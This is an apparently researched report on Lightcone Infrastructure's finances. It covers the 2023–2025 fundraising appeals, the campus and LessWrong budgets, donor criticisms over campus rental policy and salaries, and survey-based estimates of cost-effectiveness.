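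Eli Rose, a grantmaker there who had worked on several of the grants to Lightcone, said that Good Ventures decided to leave this area of work before Rose's team had decided whether to renew Lightcone's funding. Rose was not sure what the team would have chosen. Habryka and Rose both attribute the loss of funding to the funder's choice, not to the staff judging Lightcone's work poor. But Habryka goes further than Rose, writing that the staff think Lightcone is probably still highly cost-effective. Rose thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" but had no strong view of Lightcone's other projects.

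Few other institutions can fill the gap. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave a grant in 2025, but Habryka doubts its new leadership will give another. Government and company programmes for AI safety tend to fund research rather than the forums and buildings that researchers use. Even at SFF, about half of the grant recommenders usually have to stay out of decisions on Lightcone because they are friends with its staff.

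### The appeals of 2023 and 2024

| | June 2023 | November 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations and grants needed for the next year | $3.0 million | About $3 million | About $2 million |
| Target | No figure found | $3 million | $3 million |
| Raised | No total found | Just over $2 million | At least $1.6 million |
| Result of a shortfall | Not stated | Downsizing, or a loan against the neighbouring property | Below $1.4 million, closure and sale of the campus |

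The 2023 appeal followed a year in which Lightcone had spent $10.5 million, including $6.25 million on renovating the campus, $2.25 million on the team's offices and other shared spaces, and $1.2 million on LessWrong. In March 2023, Lightcone announced on LessWrong that it was closing the offices, and it had finished most of the renovation by summer. Habryka therefore budgeted $4 million for the following year: $1.6 million for staff, $1 million for interest, $1.3 million for renovating and running the campus, and $0.1 million for software. He expected $1 million in rental income, which left $3 million to raise.

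Habryka suggested that heavy users of LessWrong give $1,000, but said Lightcone also needed much larger gifts to survive. When a prospective donor asked how big a shortfall would force it to close, he did not give a figure. Institutions appear to have covered most of the need. SFF's $2.1 million for 2023 and Open Philanthropy's $3 million total $5.1 million, though some of that probably went on later years or on the deficit left by FTX.

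By 2024 Lightcone could no longer rely on Open Philanthropy for funding. In his Manifund appeal, Habryka budgeted $2.7 million net of campus income: $1.4 million for LessWrong and related sites, $0.9 million for the campus and $0.4 million for overhead. The larger appeal that November raised just over $2 million from about 600 donors.

Several readers thought $1.4 million was far too much for a website. Mikhail Samin, a former donor who now advises against giving, doubted that running, moderating and improving LessWrong should cost "many hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another commenter said a site that size could run on a tenth or even a hundredth of the money. Habryka replied that such a budget would buy standard forum software and no moderation, and that forums run that way have been dying for decades.

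The Manifund budget explains much of this disagreement. Hosting and software cost $0.1 million, and the other $1.3 million paid for staff, so the critics are roughly right about the cost of keeping the pages online. It is harder to judge how much the programming and moderation are worth. Moderation has become more necessary, since submissions more than tripled in 2025 and many of them broke the site's rules on AI-written text. The programming is easier to question, because the team spent about eight staff-months that year rewriting the site's underlying code, which Habryka says was controversial among his own staff.

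Readers also questioned the salaries. One calculated that six employees shared $1.4 million, or about $230,000 each, and suggested halving their pay while Lightcone was struggling to survive. That would have saved $0.7 million a year if everyone had stayed, but the employees could earn much more elsewhere. Habryka says their pay has already fallen below the old target of 30% under industry rates because he has not raised salaries for some time.

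### The 2025 accounts

Lightcone used $3.1 million of donations in 2025:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Campus costs, including $1 million of interest for 2025 | $3.6 million |
| Campus income | −$3.2 million |
| **Campus deficit** | **$0.4 million** |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| Interest postponed from 2024 | $1.0 million |
| **Total from donations** | **$3.1 million** |

Without the postponed interest, the total would have been $2.1 million, so Habryka asked for about $2 million to keep Lightcone going in 2026.

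The campus has earned more than he first expected. In 2023 he forecast $1 million in rent for the coming year, and by the time of the Manifund appeal the campus had made about $1.1 million in nine months. Lightcone has applied for an exemption from property tax, which cost the campus about $300,000 in 2025. If the county grants the exemption and refunds the tax, the campus will have nearly broken even that year.

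The outlook for 2026 was less certain because Lightcone was losing its largest customer. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had paid about $1.2 million to book the campus for five months of 2025, but was moving its summer programme to its own building. Habryka still expected total income to rise by $100,000 to $200,000. Because the campus had so many free dates, he valued a $100,000 booking as highly as a $70,000 donation.

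Some donors would like to support only the campus or only the forum. One commenter wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organisations. They would happily have recommended the campus, but thought LessWrong encouraged groupthink and drew writers away from independent blogs. Others value the forum and see the campus as an ordinary conference centre. Habryka accepted that donors have to fund Lightcone as a whole, but said earmarking would rarely change anything. If Lightcone already plans to spend $1.4 million on LessWrong and receives $500,000 for that purpose alone, it can move $500,000 of its other money to the campus, so the earmark changes neither budget.

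The campus's $0.4 million deficit excludes the postponed interest. With that interest included, the campus used $1.4 million, or 45% of the donations used in 2025. The difference matters most to people who want to fund only the forum.

### Who may rent the campus

Samin's main complaint about the campus was that it hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. He said some of his friends regretted their gifts when they learned that Lightcone would also rent to AI companies, perhaps at a higher price. They had given to a place that was supposed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and he thought they would not have funded a venue open to anyone who paid.

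Habryka replied that Lightcone looks for clients whose work it thinks is valuable, but does not stop them from inviting people he disagrees with. If he thinks an event is harmful, he charges extra. He would charge a "huge premium" for an event meant to help OpenAI build superintelligence faster, but would probably give Google DeepMind's alignment team a discount. Samin pointed out that in 2024 Habryka had spoken only of charging a fair price "and maybe somewhat more as a tax". Habryka said the policy had not changed.

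The two statements are compatible if the surcharge depends on the harm Habryka expects. But he has explained the policy mostly in comment threads and has given no scale of charges, so donors have to trust his judgement. Samin's request that Lightcone make the policy clear to donors seems reasonable even if one agrees with the policy.

Samin also accused Habryka of mishandling information shared in confidence. Samin had told Habryka about another group's plans so that the two could coordinate, and afterwards asked him not to use the information for anything else. A week later, Habryka replied that he had already told some people and had never agreed to any conditions. Samin did not identify the group or the plans, and several readers said they could not judge the dispute.

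### The December 2025 appeal

When Habryka launched the third appeal, Lightcone had enough money in the bank for less than a month of spending. He described what would happen at three levels of funding.

With $1.4 million, Lightcone would survive but have to mortgage the neighbouring property. He expected this to cost about $70,000 a year in interest and another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income. With less than that, and no firm promises of more, he expected to shut down and start selling the campus. He would find a home for LessWrong's archive but did not want to run the site on a much smaller budget.

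With $2 million, Lightcone could carry on as before, take on at least one more major project and hire one or two people. The full goal was $3 million, and the extra million would mainly give Lightcone some reserves so that it did not run out of money again a year later. It would also pay for trial hires and contractors. Habryka's ideas for new work included AI writing tools for LessWrong, a platform for large donors and more public communication about AI risk.

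The appeal had prominent supporters, including Scott Alexander, who praised Lightcone in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* as a rare charity that effective altruists could support both for its impact and as an important part of their own community. But one donor who had given $100,000 the year before decided not to give again. This donor thought LessWrong deserved money but was unenthusiastic about Lightcone's newer projects, such as the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party could win elections. The donor would have preferred one or two people to maintain LessWrong while the rest of the team did research or built something new.

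Lightcone does not appear to have published a final total, but it probably raised enough to avoid closing. By June 2026, its *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, a page on the donation site Every.org, had recorded $1,457,155. Lightcone's main page on the same site showed $1,458,355 from 69 supporters in late August, so donations there had almost stopped.

Donors also gave through Manifund, where Habryka's account lists four gifts totaling $145,000 from around the end of December 2025. These bring the known total to about $1.6 million. If SFF paid its 12.5% match on all of it, Lightcone received about $1.8 million. Gifts of shares, direct transfers and donations through European charities could have brought the total to $2 million or more.

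### Income after the appeal

Lightcone had not published a new appeal by early December 2026. That is not much later than usual, as the 2025 appeal came out on 13 December. Donations have not stopped completely, since the same Manifund account shows a $15,000 gift in November 2026.

Lightcone may also earn income from Lightcone Commons, its new platform for large donors. The platform lets donors compare grant proposals, follow the advice of paid evaluators and share the cost of projects they all want to fund. Donors pay a fee equal to 5% of their grants, with 3% going to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators. The platform has completed its first round. Mowshowitz, who had earlier made Lightcone his top recommendation, featured the platform prominently in his December advice to donors, *Giving Tuesday* (2026).

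At 3%, donors would have to distribute about $67 million a year through the platform to cover a $2 million budget. The pool of potential donations has grown. In December 2025 Habryka gave a 35% chance that Anthropic, the AI company, would go public in 2026. He thought its employees might then be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026, although only about half would reach charities. Anthropic has since gone public, as Chen noted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026). If 2% of $5 billion passed through the platform, Lightcone would earn $3 million.

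Habryka said in 2025 that he would not want employees of the leading AI companies to provide more than about 40% to 50% of Lightcone's funding. He feared that these donors would share similar views and might all stop giving if Lightcone criticised their employers. He made an exception for Google DeepMind's safety staff, whom he considers more independent. It is unclear whether he would count platform fees towards the limit.

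### Estimates of cost-effectiveness

The best evidence for giving to Lightcone comes from two Open Philanthropy surveys, which about 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. Open Philanthropy invited people it considered to be doing promising work on risks such as those from AI, and asked what had helped them enter the field or do better work.

For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy gave more weight to people whose work it thought more valuable, then divided each organisation's cost by its weighted score. LessWrong cost $46 per point, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. SPARC did best at $9, but it relied heavily on volunteers whose time the estimate left out. The comparison covered only some organisations, chosen partly because their budgets were easy to obtain.

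Habryka made a similar calculation from the 2023 results, which show how often people placed something among their four most important influences. He divided each organisation's mentions by its estimated spending between 2020 and early 2023. His results do not all fit the same length of time, so the last column shows them recalculated over three and a quarter years.

| | Mentions | Estimated yearly spending | Mentions per $1 million (Habryka) | Mentions per $1 million (recalculated) |
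|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5 million | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Lightcone ranks first either way, but the lead is small and the budgets are rough guesses. Habryka called the exercise an abuse of numbers and concluded only that Lightcone is competitive with the best alternatives by this narrow measure.

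Rose thought the general method made sense but pointed out two weaknesses. Most people who took the survey had benefited from these organisations, so it would miss anyone LessWrong had discouraged or misled. It also measured past results, which may be a poor guide to what an extra donation would achieve. LessWrong's users write most of its content for free, so its value may grow slowly as its budget rises. Rose guessed that Lightcone's returns diminish 3 to 10 times more steeply than those of many other grantees, but called this "a very made-up number". As a crude illustration, dividing Habryka's figure of 6.8 by three gives 2.3, below everything else in the table.

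How much this matters depends on how close Lightcone is to closing. A donation that helps Lightcone reach $1.4 million may help save the whole forum, so the forum's overall value is the right thing to consider. Between $2 million and $3 million, donations mostly fund reserves and new projects, and Rose's caution applies in full. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who gave $3,000 in the 2024 appeal, reasoned similarly. He thought Lightcone was a good cause up to the roughly $3 million it then needed to avoid major cuts, but that any further money would probably do more good elsewhere.

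Habryka's estimate of the campus's value is based on what clients would pay. Lightcone asked many of them for the most they would pay for an event, estimated its own extra cost of hosting it, and charged the midpoint. On average, clients valued an event at twice the extra cost, so an event that cost Lightcone an extra $100 was worth $200 to the client, who paid $150. The value was therefore a third higher than the price. Applying that ratio to forecast income of $3.1 million for 2025 gives a value of about $4.1 million, compared with costs of $3.6 million. Clients could get a lower price by understating what they would pay, which would make the estimate too low. But the estimate counts only the value to clients, so it supports funding the campus only if their work is worth funding.

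His estimates for *AI 2027* are much less reliable. The AI Futures Project wrote this scenario of rapid AI progress, and Lightcone made the website. It drew about 10 million page views in 2025. Buying that traffic through advertising at $2 a click would have cost $20 million. Running ads on the site would have earned about $20,000, a thousand times less.

Habryka also compared *AI 2027* with 80,000 Hours, which spends about $15 million a year and whose content received fewer hours of attention. If that budget is worthwhile, he argued, *AI 2027* was worth at least $15 million. He gave Lightcone 30% of the credit, or $4.5 million, which is more than twice what it needs in donations each year. The *AI 2027* team put Lightcone's share closer to 15%, or about $2.3 million, which is roughly what it needs for one year. Habryka acknowledged that these figures measure attention and do not show whether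 the scenario did any good.

Even donors who accept that Lightcone does a lot of good may prefer another charity. Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, thinks highly of Lightcone but would rather fund policy work. He imagined ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth 1 point, and supposed that Lightcone made each of them 20% better. That would make Lightcone worth 2 points, compared with the 5 he gave well-chosen policy work. He made up these numbers to illustrate the argument, and if the improvement were 50% instead, Lightcone would also be worth 5 points. The surveys show that many people in the field credit LessWrong with helping them, but they don't measure how much it improved their work.
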